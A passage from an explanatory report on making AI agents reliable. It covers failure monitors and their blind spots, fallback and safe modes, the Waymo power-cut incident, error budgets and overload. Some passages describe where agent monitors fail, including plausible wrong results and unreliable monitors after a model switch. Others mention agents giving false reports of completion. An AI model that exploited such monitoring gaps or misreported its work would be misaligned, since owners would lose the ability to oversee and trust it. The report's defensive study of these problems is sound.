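| Baidya and colleagues | Dialogues, app use, household tasks in text | Classifies 68–95% of runs correctly | Counted in the accuracy | Less than a thousandth of a GPT-5.2 monitor |
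| PrefixGuard | Web, customer service, terminal and other tool tasks | 56–93% of failed runs | Set at 10%; 11–13% on customer service | No language-model call |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maths, coding, research questions | Finds the decisive step in 59.5% of failed runs | 2.4% | One call to a 7-billion-parameter model per step |
| Dubey, monitor | Tool tasks that end in a total | 54% of failures | 17% | Under a millisecond per step |
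| Dubey, fixed checks | The same | 60%, or 96% with the check for required calls | 0 of 63 healthy runs | Simple recalculation |

The rows measure different things on different tasks, so they can't be ranked. The false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is impressive compared with the 43.2 percent that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, had in the same test. But Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its goal. Real agents often make such mistakes and recover, and those runs are probably the most likely to set off a false alarm.

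False alarms matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent completes 950 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The monitor raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. An owner who gets mostly false alarms will soon stop reading them.

A monitor can also have a high detection rate but give little warning. In the PrefixGuard tests, an older method of spotting unusual logs caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but on average with only 4 to 8 percent of the run left. PrefixGuard raised its alerts with an average of 15 to 39 percent of the run left, counting missed failures as zero.

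Showing that a check rarely stops good runs takes a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of good runs survive, a tester needs 299 good test runs with no wrongful stops. If the true share of good runs that survive is *s*, the chance that all *n* test runs survive is *s* to the power *n*, and at *s* = 0.99 that chance first falls below 5 percent when *n* is 299. Ruan and colleagues also point out that errors can accumulate across steps. Two checks that each spare 98 percent of good runs may together spare only 96 percent.

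These monitors depend heavily on the setting in which they were calibrated. When Dubey moved a monitor from one model to another, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised its AUROC to 0.885. If an agent switches model providers during an outage, its monitor could become unreliable just when the owner needs it. The PrefixGuard tests did not include unseen tasks or agents.

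A monitor's detection rate also depends on the type of failure. Dubey's monitor detected 48 to 100 percent of loops, depending on the setting, but at most 20 percent of cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. A language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18 percent of corrupted tool results. The monitor caught all the corrupted results on the same data. Neither a monitor nor a judge can detect a wrong but plausible number from the trace alone. The monitor missed all seven runs that ended without an answer, but a five-line check for an empty final step caught them. The fixed checks are the better choice where the right result is easy to specify. On 120 new runs, they caught 93 percent of failures and raised no false alarms among 64 healthy runs.

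### The reply from the side of self-monitoring

Defenders of self-monitoring answer that an outside observer may know that something is wrong without knowing what. Azure's engineers had this problem themselves. When a storage or network fault crashed a virtual machine, the detector in the compute cluster could attribute the crash to the virtual machine's own software, and the teams responsible for different parts blamed each other. A missing briefing looks the same from outside whether the cause is an expired login or an exhausted quota.

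Huang and colleagues at Azure would supplement outside observation with measurements from inside the system. For the virtual machine with the broken network, they suggest reading performance counters inside the machine. They would also combine observations from many components in a separate layer outside the core system. In a later talk, Ryan Huang presented Panorama, a system that turns any component into an observer of the others. An agent's mail server and calendar could serve as observers, since each has its own record of what the agent did.

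Another objection is that acting on an accurate warning can do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions. On a set of research questions, these interventions reduced the success rate of an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 percent to between 35 and 39 percent. With another model, GLM-4.7, the success rate fell by at most about 4 percentage points.

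The explanation is that interventions rescue some failing runs and disrupt some good ones. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a 50-task pilot on household tasks, *r* was about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if more than 82 percent of tasks failed. About 89 percent did, and the full test showed a gain of 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before anyone switches interventions on. Its estimate of *d* is rough, however, because an agent that fails 89 percent of 50 tasks succeeds at only five or six.

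The formula also shows why precise checks are valuable. When *d* is zero, intervention can't lower the success rate, however rarely the agent fails. Dubey's fixed checks flagged no correct runs, so intervention harmed none of them. He used the checks to roll faulty runs back to the last step that gathered facts, told the agent which check had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16 percent for a plain retry, and raised success over all 120 runs from 52 to 73 percent.

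Outside monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent, and can overwhelm users if it is badly calibrated, as Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* acknowledges. The paper recommends basing the strength of monitoring on the stakes, whether the agent's actions can be undone and how much freedom the agent has. On that basis, a payment agent may justify a judge at every step, while a morning briefing needs little more than an alarm if it doesn't arrive and an occasional probe.

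Finally, the monitoring program also needs monitoring, because it can fail unnoticed, as Wu's watchdog program did. Two monitoring programs can check each other, but if they share a computer, a network or a model provider, one fault can stop both. A simple program on separate equipment has fewer ways to fail. It can also send the owner a short daily message that all checks passed. If the program fails, the message won't arrive, but the owner still has to notice that it's missing.

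## The case for reduced service and the case for stopping

An agent that finds a fault in itself can offer reduced service or stop until someone repairs it. If it has lost access to its calendar, for example, it could still send a briefing with the weather and the email summary, or it could send only an error message. Supporters of reduced service argue that most of the agent still works, and that the owner would rather have that part than nothing. Supporters of stopping reply that a reduced mode is usually the least tested part of the system, and that the agent enters it when its owner knows least about its condition.

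### How to define a reduced mode

A designer has to rank the agent's functions both by how much the owner would miss them and by how much damage they could do if they went wrong. The rankings can conflict. The owner may value automatic bill payment most, but the agent should give it up first when it has incomplete information. Each mode then needs a list of what still works, conditions for entering and leaving it, and a message that tells the owner which mode is active. For a personal assistant, the result might look like this:

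| Mode | What still works | Enter when | Leave when | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | – | – | Nothing special |
| No calendar | Briefing without appointments; email; bills | Three calendar requests in a row fail | The agent reads a planted event correctly five times in a row | A note at the top of the briefing |
| Read-only | Briefing; draft replies, but no sending or paying | The main model is down and a backup has taken over | The main model passes test tasks for an hour | A chat message on entering and leaving |
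| Stopped | Nothing | The agent can't read its own memory | The owner restarts it | An alert from a separate watchdog |

Without the note, a briefing that has lost its calendar section looks the same as one for a day with no appointments.

Degraded service needs its own specification, because under an instruction such as "do what you can" nobody could tell it from broken service. In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) proposed a precise way to write one. They start from the constraints that a program can satisfy when everything around it works. While it satisfies them all, the program must meet its preferred specification. If it has to give some up, a looser specification applies, which also permits some behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". For example, a worker program that normally takes the oldest job from a queue might take the oldest unlocked job when another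 worker has locked the first. Jobs may then finish out of order, but the worker still can't take just any job.

Herlihy and Wing call the family of specifications a relaxation lattice. Suppose a briefing depends on two constraints: the agent can reach the calendar, and it can reach the mailbox. There are four specifications: a full briefing, one without appointments, one without email, and one with neither. The full briefing is the strictest and the one with neither is the loosest. Of the two in between, neither is stricter than the other. With *n* constraints there can be 2 to the power *n* specifications, so an agent with ten tools could have 1,024. A designer would group these into a few modes, as in the table. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* presents algorithms that build the reduced program. The designer picks a subset of the requirements, such as the critical ones,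 and the resulting program is guaranteed to satisfy that subset.

### Safe mode and the minimal risk condition

Some reduced modes exist only to keep the system safe until help arrives. A spacecraft that detects a fault it can't resolve typically enters safe mode. It switches off its scientific instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun, and maintains its temperature and radio link while it waits for instructions from Earth. This works because a coasting spacecraft can usually wait for days. But waiting can ruin a manoeuvre that can't be repeated, such as braking into orbit around a planet, so mission teams may program the craft beforehand to continue despite some faults.

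The equivalent for automated vehicles is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. A level 4 system must reach this condition without a person's help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over.

It is difficult to define a safe stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reports that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard for stops to the definition. He argues that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 may be the more accurate label.

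### A telescope with four levels of control

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent with a complete chain of reduced modes. The agent has been running since April 2026 at a solar telescope in Ganyu, on the Chinese coast. Three perception agents watch for clouds, poor image quality and solar flares, and a central model decides what to observe.

| Level | Who or what decides | When it applies |
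|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model, with advice from the perception agents | Normal operation |
| 1 | A local language model, with plain data summaries instead of advice | The remote model is unreachable |
| 2 | The older scheduler, which follows fixed rules | The local model also fails |
| 3 | Human observers | Everything else has failed |

The older scheduler is a good fallback because the telescope ran on it for two and a half years, and its safety layer still checks every command from the language model. The local model is a much weaker fallback. Tong and colleagues have not yet benchmarked it, because the station lacks the necessary hardware. They also tested most of the system on archived data instead of live observations.

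Their conclusion that the telescope can never become less capable than it was under the fixed rules is too strong. The safety checks reject commands that break physical limits, but a permitted command can still be a poor choice. If the model wrongly predicted clouds and paused observation on a clear morning, the fixed rules would have done better.

A monitoring program tests whether the remote model answers. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system drops to level 1 within one check cycle, which takes less than a minute. A single successful call restores level 0.

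Such a rule could make the system switch back and forth between levels. Suppose the connection is poor, the monitor makes one test call a minute, and each call independently has a 50 percent chance of failing. It then takes 14 calls on average to get three failures in a row, but only two to get a success. The system would spend about 14 minutes at level 0, then two at level 1, and repeat this cycle 90 times a day. For most of that time, it would be relying on a model that failed to answer half its calls.

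The usual remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to require more than a single success before the agent returns to full service. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only the rule for returning.

| Successes in a row needed to return | Average stay in the reduced mode | Round trips per day | Delay after a real recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 90 | About 1 minute |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 51 | About 3 minutes |
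| 5 | 62 minutes | 19 | About 5 minutes |
| 10 | 34 hours | Fewer than 1 | About 10 minutes |

Requiring five or ten successes adds a delay of only a few minutes after a real recovery. Real network faults tend to come in bursts, so the actual number of switches could be far lower. A single uninterrupted outage would cause only one switch and one switch back under any of these rules. Tong and colleagues report no test of repeated switching, but their system logs every switch, so an auditor could check how often it happens.

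### Circuit breakers

The telescope's rule resembles a circuit breaker, a common device in web services. A circuit breaker counts failed calls to another service and, past a limit, blocks further calls for a set time. It then lets a trial call through and resumes normal traffic if the call succeeds. Lengthening the wait after each relapse also reduces switching.

A circuit breaker's main purpose is to take load off a struggling service. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022) points out that overload often triggers retries, which add to the overload. He answers his title's question with "Maybe", depending on the problem. A breaker can also make a partial failure worse. If a calendar service fails for one of an agent's five users, a breaker that counts all failures together may cut off the other four. Agent software has started to include circuit breakers anyway. *EFFGEN*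 (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that ships with them and with a tool for injecting faults to test them.

### Stopping as a way to recover

Gray's fail-fast module stops as soon as it detects a fault, which limits how far a wrong value can spread. Suppose an agent reads a bank balance that fails a basic check. If it stops there, the error message points to the balance. If it carries on and pays three bills, the first sign of trouble may be a bounced payment two days later.

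Gray intended his 1985 design to keep the service running when one process stops. A second copy of the process takes over, and transactions (groups of operations that take effect either completely or not at all) undo any half-finished work. Most personal agents have no second copy, and nobody can undo a sent email. An agent that adopts only the stopping from Gray's design contains the fault but interrupts the service.

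*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes programs that can be stopped only by crashing them and started only by running their recovery code. Candea and Fox reasoned that any serious program needs working recovery code anyway, because it has to survive a power cut, and that an orderly shutdown adds another procedure that can go wrong. Because recovery runs at every start, its bugs show up early.

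To work this way, an agent must keep its lasting state outside the running process. Before paying a bill, for example, it would save the payment with a unique number, and after a crash it would look up that number at the bank before trying again. A supervisor could then kill a stuck agent at any moment without risking a double payment. But restarting only clears faults in the program's temporary state, so it won't fix an expired login.

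### Amazon's objection to fallback

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon, distrusts emergency code for similar reasons. His 2019 AWS essay, *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, explains why the company almost never uses fallback. It grew out of a 2006 internal paper, *Modes Considered Harmful*, which treats the number of modes in a distributed system as one of the most important measures of its complexity.

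Gabrielson distinguishes failover, which repeats the operation on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. Switching an agent to another model provider is closer to fallback, even though the request is almost the same, because the other model may format its answers differently and make different mistakes.

His main example is an outage at Amazon's shop around 2001. A new feature displayed the shipping speed of every product, and some pages showed 25 or more products. The database that held the speeds couldn't handle that many requests, so the developers gave each web server a cache, a separate program that kept copies of the answers. They also added a fallback that made a server query the database directly if its cache failed.

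This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the database locked up. Pages waiting for it stopped loading, so the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database, stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds. Gabrielson calls the reasoning behind the fallback illogical, since the cache existed because the database could not handle the load.

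Testing would probably not have caught this problem, which appeared only when many caches failed together. A test that switched off one cache would have passed, because the database could handle one extra server. Agents that share a backup model with a limited quota have the same weakness.

A fallback can also hide the fault that triggered it. If an agent's main access key expires, the agent may run on its backup provider for weeks, and its owner will learn about the key only when the backup fails too. By then both need repair, and the older fault may be hard to trace. Amazon monitors how often its services retry and alerts the responsible team if the rate rises. An agent could track how often it uses a fallback in the same way.

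AWS prefers to make the main path more reliable or return the error to the caller. It also delivers data before anyone needs it. For example, it sends its rented servers access credentials that stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in the delivery system does no harm. An agent could likewise renew its calendar login before it expires. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson wants it in constant use. An agent might send one routine job in ten to its backup model every day, so that any fault in the backup shows up during normal operation.

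Amazon's advice for AI agents is more favourable to fallback. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends classifying each failure first, then retrying transient ones and handling persistent ones with reduced answers, cached answers or human review. Organisations use these fallbacks at the fourth of its five maturity levels, but test them alongside the main path only at the fifth. An organisation at the fourth level could therefore have the kind of untested fallback that Gabrielson warns about. The difference in tone is understandable because language-model agents fail more often than a mature database, and their operators can't fix a model provider's faults themselves.

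### The San Francisco power cut

Human help is a common last fallback for agents, and a power outage on 20 December 2025 tested it at scale. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. The company introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller outages.

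Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but many asked for confirmation at the same time. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the state regulator that the first signals failed around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, response times lengthened, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

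A simple model shows how quickly such a scheme can break down. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, and each request takes a minute to answer. If each car requests help once every four hours of driving, about three requests arrive per minute, and the workers can answer most of them at once, so the typical delay is about a minute. If a power cut makes each car request help once an hour, more than 13 requests arrive per minute at first, and the workers can answer only ten. The queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still, each for about 20 minutes. It then stops growing because waiting cars don't send new requests, which brings the arrival rate down to ten per minute.

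The real numbers were different, and Waymo has not published how many requests it received. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. That may be plenty when cars need help independently of one another, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. The outage also hit some of Waymo's own facilities, and the company had begun recalling cars for that separate reason at about 3 p.m. Smith adds that if the outage had also disabled mobile networks, the cars could have received no remote help at all.

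Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. However, the filing doesn't give the lengths of the stops, and a forty-minute stop has very different effects from a two-minute one.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that during the outage one disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline was a second human fallback that failed under the same load. The agency warns that its records undercount the incidents and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of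 the outage.

Suspending the service did not immediately help. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because the cars were still on the streets and had to get somewhere safe. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems right about the software that recognised dark signals, but the rule that made a car wait in an intersection for an answer was part of the design, which gave the car no better option when the answer was slow.

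Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's product director as saying that cars in such a region no longer need to request help at dark signals. This removes the bottleneck, but also a human check in unusual conditions.

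A reduced mode can also avoid the dangerous situation altogether. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country in November 2026, after California banned it from the state's freeways. Its taxis continued on local roads, so passengers kept a slower version of the service. But this limit did not cover every known fault. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the cars also had trouble at intersections where people direct traffic. Local roads have those too, so Waymo had to address that fault with a software update.

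### When to continue and when to stop

Let *w* be the chance that a reduced mode produces a wrong result that nobody catches in time, *H* the harm of such a result, and *D* the harm of stopping until someone repairs the fault. Continuing is better on average if *wH* is less than *D*.

Suppose an agent's main model is down, its backup misreads one invoice in 200, and a misdirected payment costs $2,000. Each payment made with the backup then has an expected cost of $10. The agent should pay a bill that is due today if the late fee is $40, but it should stop if the bill isn't due for a week, because waiting would cost almost nothing.

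Detectability changes *w*. If checking the account number and amount caught nine out of ten misreadings, the expected cost would fall to $1, and continuing would make sense more often. Reversibility changes *H*, since a payment the bank can recall does much less damage than one it can't. Drafting an email is safer than sending it for the same reason, so an agent can often keep a function running by leaving its last, irreversible step to the owner.

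The owner can estimate *w* only if the reduced mode runs often enough to produce data, which is another reason to use a backup on ordinary days. Averages can also mislead when the worst case is very bad. Few people would accept a small chance of losing their savings to avoid a series of late fees, even if the expected cost were lower.

*D* depends on where the agent stops as well as how long it stops for. A briefing agent can stop at any point, but a car can't safely stop in an intersection, and even a car that stops somewhere harmless may not be able to stay there. On 4 July 2026, post-fireworks traffic in San Francisco stranded dozens of Waymos, and ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. Software agents can also stop at a bad point. An agent moving its owner's files to a new drive should finish or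 undo the current file's move before it stops, and its designer has to choose between the two before the first fault occurs.

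## The case for refusing new work when service falls below target

An agent that keeps running after a fault still receives requests, and someone has to decide which ones it should accept. On the service-level view, the owner sets a numerical reliability target in advance, and the agent refuses new work when it falls below that target. Supporters argue that more work gives an unreliable agent more chances to fail and takes time away from repairs. They also argue that an agent with more work than it can finish tends to be late with all of it, including jobs it could have finished on time if it had refused a few others.

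### What counts as a good job

Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends defining each indicator as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. For an agent, the obvious event is a job, which can go wrong in at least four ways that matter to users.

| Indicator | A job is good if | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | It ran to the end and produced a result | Compare the run history with the register of jobs | A job that nobody registered |
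| Correct | An independent check finds the right result | Inspect the file, calendar or account afterwards | Work with no checkable answer |
| On time | The result reached the user by the deadline | Record the time of arrival on the user's side | A punctual wrong answer |
| Honestly reported | The agent's account matches what happened | Compare the account with the tool log | Claims that no log covers |

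Whether a job finished is the easiest of these to measure, so it may end up being the only one measured. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk on service levels for Bloomberg's language-model platform, Bloomberg engineers Griffith and Furino (2025) give a sample objective that 99.9 percent of calls succeed. A call succeeds if it doesn't return a server error, so a fluent wrong answer would count as a success. They list the correctness of model output among the main difficulties, but it is harder to quantify.

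Google suggests measuring correctness either with test tasks that have known answers or by recalculating a sample of results with a separate method, which usually needs more resources. Test tasks are only informative if they resemble real ones. For example, an agent that reads every test calendar event correctly may still misread a recurring meeting in another time zone.

An agent that scores 99 percent on each of the four indicators can still have only 96 percent of its jobs good in every respect, if the misses fall on different jobs. Google would also track the share of responses that users received complete rather than reduced. Without that figure, a briefing that has lacked its calendar section for a month could still score 100 percent for finishing on time.

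### What an average success rate leaves out

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that one can learn little about how dependable an agent is from its success rate. They borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs and times |
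| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, when tools or data change format, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC, and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the share *p* of runs that succeed, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time on ten tasks can score very differently. If one completes the same eight tasks in every run and always fails the other two, it scores 1. If the other completes each task in four runs out of five, it scores 0.36. The first agent's owner can have it refuse the two tasks it always fails. The second agent has no such tasks to refuse, although a second attempt would usually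 work if a check caught the failure.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

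Most models kept nearly all of their success rate when the researchers injected tool faults, though many were still sensitive to rewording. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, but they improved at telling their own successes from their failures only in customer service. They also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study used one harness per benchmark, and another harness might give different results.

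Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe breaches. An owner should probably do the same, so that a misdirected payment doesn't count the same as a late weather report. The owner also has to add measures for missed deadlines and false reports of completion, since none of their twelve measures directly covers either.

### An error budget for 1,200 jobs

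An agent that runs 40 jobs a day runs 1,200 in 30 days. If its objective is a 98 percent success rate, its error budget is 2 percent of those jobs, or 24 failures.

In this example, the agent fails 15 jobs in the first ten days, but its error budget for those days is 8. Griffith and Furino define the burn rate as the errors in a period divided by the error budget for that period. Here it is 15/8, or 1.875. A burn rate of 1 would use up the full budget on the last day. At 1.5 failures a day, this agent uses it up on day 16.

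Burn rates over short periods are noisy. The budget for a single day is 0.8 failures, so two failures give a burn rate of 2.5, and an agent performing exactly at target would have two or more failures on about one day in five. But it would have 15 or more in ten days less than 2 percent of the time, so the ten-day figure is good evidence of a real problem. Griffith and Furino therefore compare several periods to tell a brief incident from a persistent fault. For the budget itself, Google prefers a rolling four-week window, which always contains the same number of weekends.

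Even the monthly total is partly luck. If each job has an independent 2 percent chance of failing, the agent averages 24 failures a month but exceeds 24 in about 45 percent of months. To exceed 24 in only 5 percent of months, it would need a true failure rate of about 1.45 percent. Real failures also tend to cluster, because one expired login breaks every job that needs the calendar, which makes monthly totals vary more. A policy that reacts to every small overrun would therefore often penalize an agent that is performing as its owner asked.

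Undetected failures cause the opposite mistake. If 30 jobs fail in a month but the checks catch only 60 percent of them, the record contains 18 failures. A quarter of the budget seems to be left when the agent has exceeded it by a quarter. Worse, the owner could improve the figure by removing a check. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template from Google, partly covers this case. It requires the team to work on reliability if engineers discover wrongly classified errors that would have put the service over budget, but this helps only after somebody has found the errors.

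### What happens when the budget runs out

Under Thurgood's template, if a service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs. The freeze applies whatever caused the overrun. The team must then work on reliability if its own code or procedures were at fault, but it may continue with other work if, for example, a company-wide network problem used up the budget. Any single incident that uses more than 20 percent of the budget requires a written review. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

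GitLab, which hosts software projects, sets out a milder policy in *Engineering Error Budgets*. Its target of 99.95 percent availability allows about 20 minutes of downtime in 28 days. A team that exceeds this allowance must treat new features as secondary, and may face further restrictions if it does so three months in a row.

Both policies let users keep sending requests but restrict changes to the software, because changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages by Thurgood's account. For an agent, one more weather summary resembles ordinary traffic, and refusing it would do little for reliability unless the agent is overloaded. A request to start managing the owner's bank account is closer to a software release, because it brings new tools, credentials and ways of failing. The error budget is therefore a good reason to refuse that request.

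*The CASE Framework* (2026) adapts the idea to company agents in this spirit. Its budget counts made-up actions, breaches of policy and cost overruns as well as ordinary failures. Agents gain autonomy while the budget is healthy and move towards human review as it shrinks, and when it runs out they get no further autonomy. For a personal agent with a budget of 24 failures, a policy might look like this:

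| Failures in the past 30 days | New work the agent accepts |
|---|---|
| 0–12 | Any task within its permissions |
| 13–24 | Only kinds of task it has done before |
| More than 24 | Repairs, urgent requests, and tasks the owner approves one by one |

Counting failures still gives them all equal weight. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes a budget of possible loss for groups of agents whose actions can't be fully undone, such as payments and deletions. Trusted software outside the agents adds up the possible loss from each action and refuses any action that would take the total over the limit. In a controlled study, checking actions one at a time let a group exceed its risk limit by up to 48 times, even though each check worked correctly. The shared budget kept the total within the limit whenever the software estimated the possible losses correctly. Mohammadi regards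 making those estimates as the main unsolved problem.

A budget also counts failures whose cause has since been fixed. If the agent in the example exceeds its budget on day 16 and its owner repairs the fault that afternoon, the earliest failures stay in a 30-day window until day 31, so the agent would refuse new work for two weeks after it had recovered. An owner could avoid this by lifting the freeze once the agent has passed a series of test tasks.

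### Why a nearly full agent is slow

Overload is a separate reason to refuse work, and it applies even to an agent that never makes a mistake. An agent might do tasks one at a time, in order of arrival, and be able to finish an average of 10 an hour. In the simplest queueing model, tasks arrive at random and vary in length, and the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(10 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of tasks arriving per hour.

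| Arrivals per hour | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 99 |

Between the top and bottom rows, a workload increase of less than a quarter raises the delay twentyfold. The agent can't store idle time, so it can clear the backlog from a burst of requests only with its spare capacity. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, spare capacity is a tenth of a task per hour, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit.

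Refusing a few tasks lets the agent finish the rest much sooner. If the agent in the bottom row refuses new tasks whenever it already has ten unfinished, it refuses about 9 percent of tasks, and the average completion time for the rest falls from 10 hours to about half an hour. Without a limit, it would finish nearly all tasks too late to be useful. This is the best argument for refusal, and it doesn't depend on the agent's success rate.

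### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original burst is over. Without them, a queue eventually clears if arrivals drop below capacity. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) treats such a retry storm as the standard example of a metastable failure, in which the effects of a temporary problem outlast it. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes four classes, because the initial shock and the effect that sustains the failure can each add load or reduce capacity. An agent might meet a mixed case, in which its model provider loses capacity for a minute and the agent's own retries add enough load to keep the provider busy for an hour.

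Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced this failure on a real model server. Calls arrived at 60 percent of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 270 percent. Each client gave up after two minutes and, if retries were on, tried again up to three times. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in the 12 minutes after the burst. "Cancelled" means that the server stopped working on a call once its client had given up.

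| Setting | Calls after the burst that got an answer | Service recovered within 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 72–75% | Yes, after 8–9 minutes |
| No retries, abandoned calls cancelled | 89–91% | Yes, after 6 minutes |
| Retries | 0% | No |
| Retries, abandoned calls cancelled | 13–15% | No |

With four attempts per call, a load of 60 percent becomes 240 percent, so the server could never catch up. More surprisingly, cancelling abandoned calls didn't solve the problem. Zhang and Wang's traces suggest that the queue had grown to about two minutes' worth of calls. A retry went to the back and typically reached the front less than half a second before its client gave up. The server then began work on it, dropped it and received the next retry. At its default settings, about 84 to 85 percent of the prompt text the server processed belonged to calls it later dropped.

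At the same settings, the server's usual counter of processed text missed about half the prompt text, because it counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. A monitor relying on it would have underestimated the load when an accurate figure mattered most.

When the server refused new calls once it had 100 waiting or running, service recovered as early as the definition of recovery allowed. This helped later users, but only about 41 percent of callers during the burst got an answer, compared with 52 percent when the server refused nothing. Recovery also depended on the size of the burst. With retries on, all three models the researchers tested recovered without help after a burst at 150 percent of capacity.

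### A deadline test for one more task

A limit on the number of tasks ignores how long they take and when they are due. An agent that has this information can check whether a new task fits. Suppose an agent has two tasks and works on one at a time. Task A needs 3 hours and is due by hour 4, and task B needs 4 hours and is due by hour 8. The agent can do A and then B, finishing at hour 7 with an hour to spare. Then someone asks for task C, which needs 2 hours and is due by hour 6.

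If all the tasks are ready to start, the test is whether the total work due by each deadline fits within the hours available before it.

| Deadline | Work due by then, A and B only | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 4 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Hour 6 | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Hour 8 | 7 hours | 9 hours |

The agent could do C straight after A and finish it at hour 5, within C's deadline. But B would then finish at hour 9, an hour late. No other order helps, because 9 hours of work don't fit into 8. An agent that checked only C's deadline would accept C and miss B's deadline. After running the test, the agent can instead refuse C or offer to finish it by hour 9.

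The test assumes that every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a failure shows only at the end, the agent has no time to retry either task. A retry of A would finish at hour 6, after its deadline, and would make B late too. The chance that both A and B are on time is therefore 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, even without C. Each task takes 1.25 attempts on average, so A and B together need 8.75 hours when only 8 are available, and the agent has arguably accepted too much work already.

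A cautious version of the test would therefore use the expected time including retries, which requires a realistic success rate for each kind of task. That rate could come from the agent's past record, or from its own forecasts if they prove accurate.

### Agent systems that limit their own work

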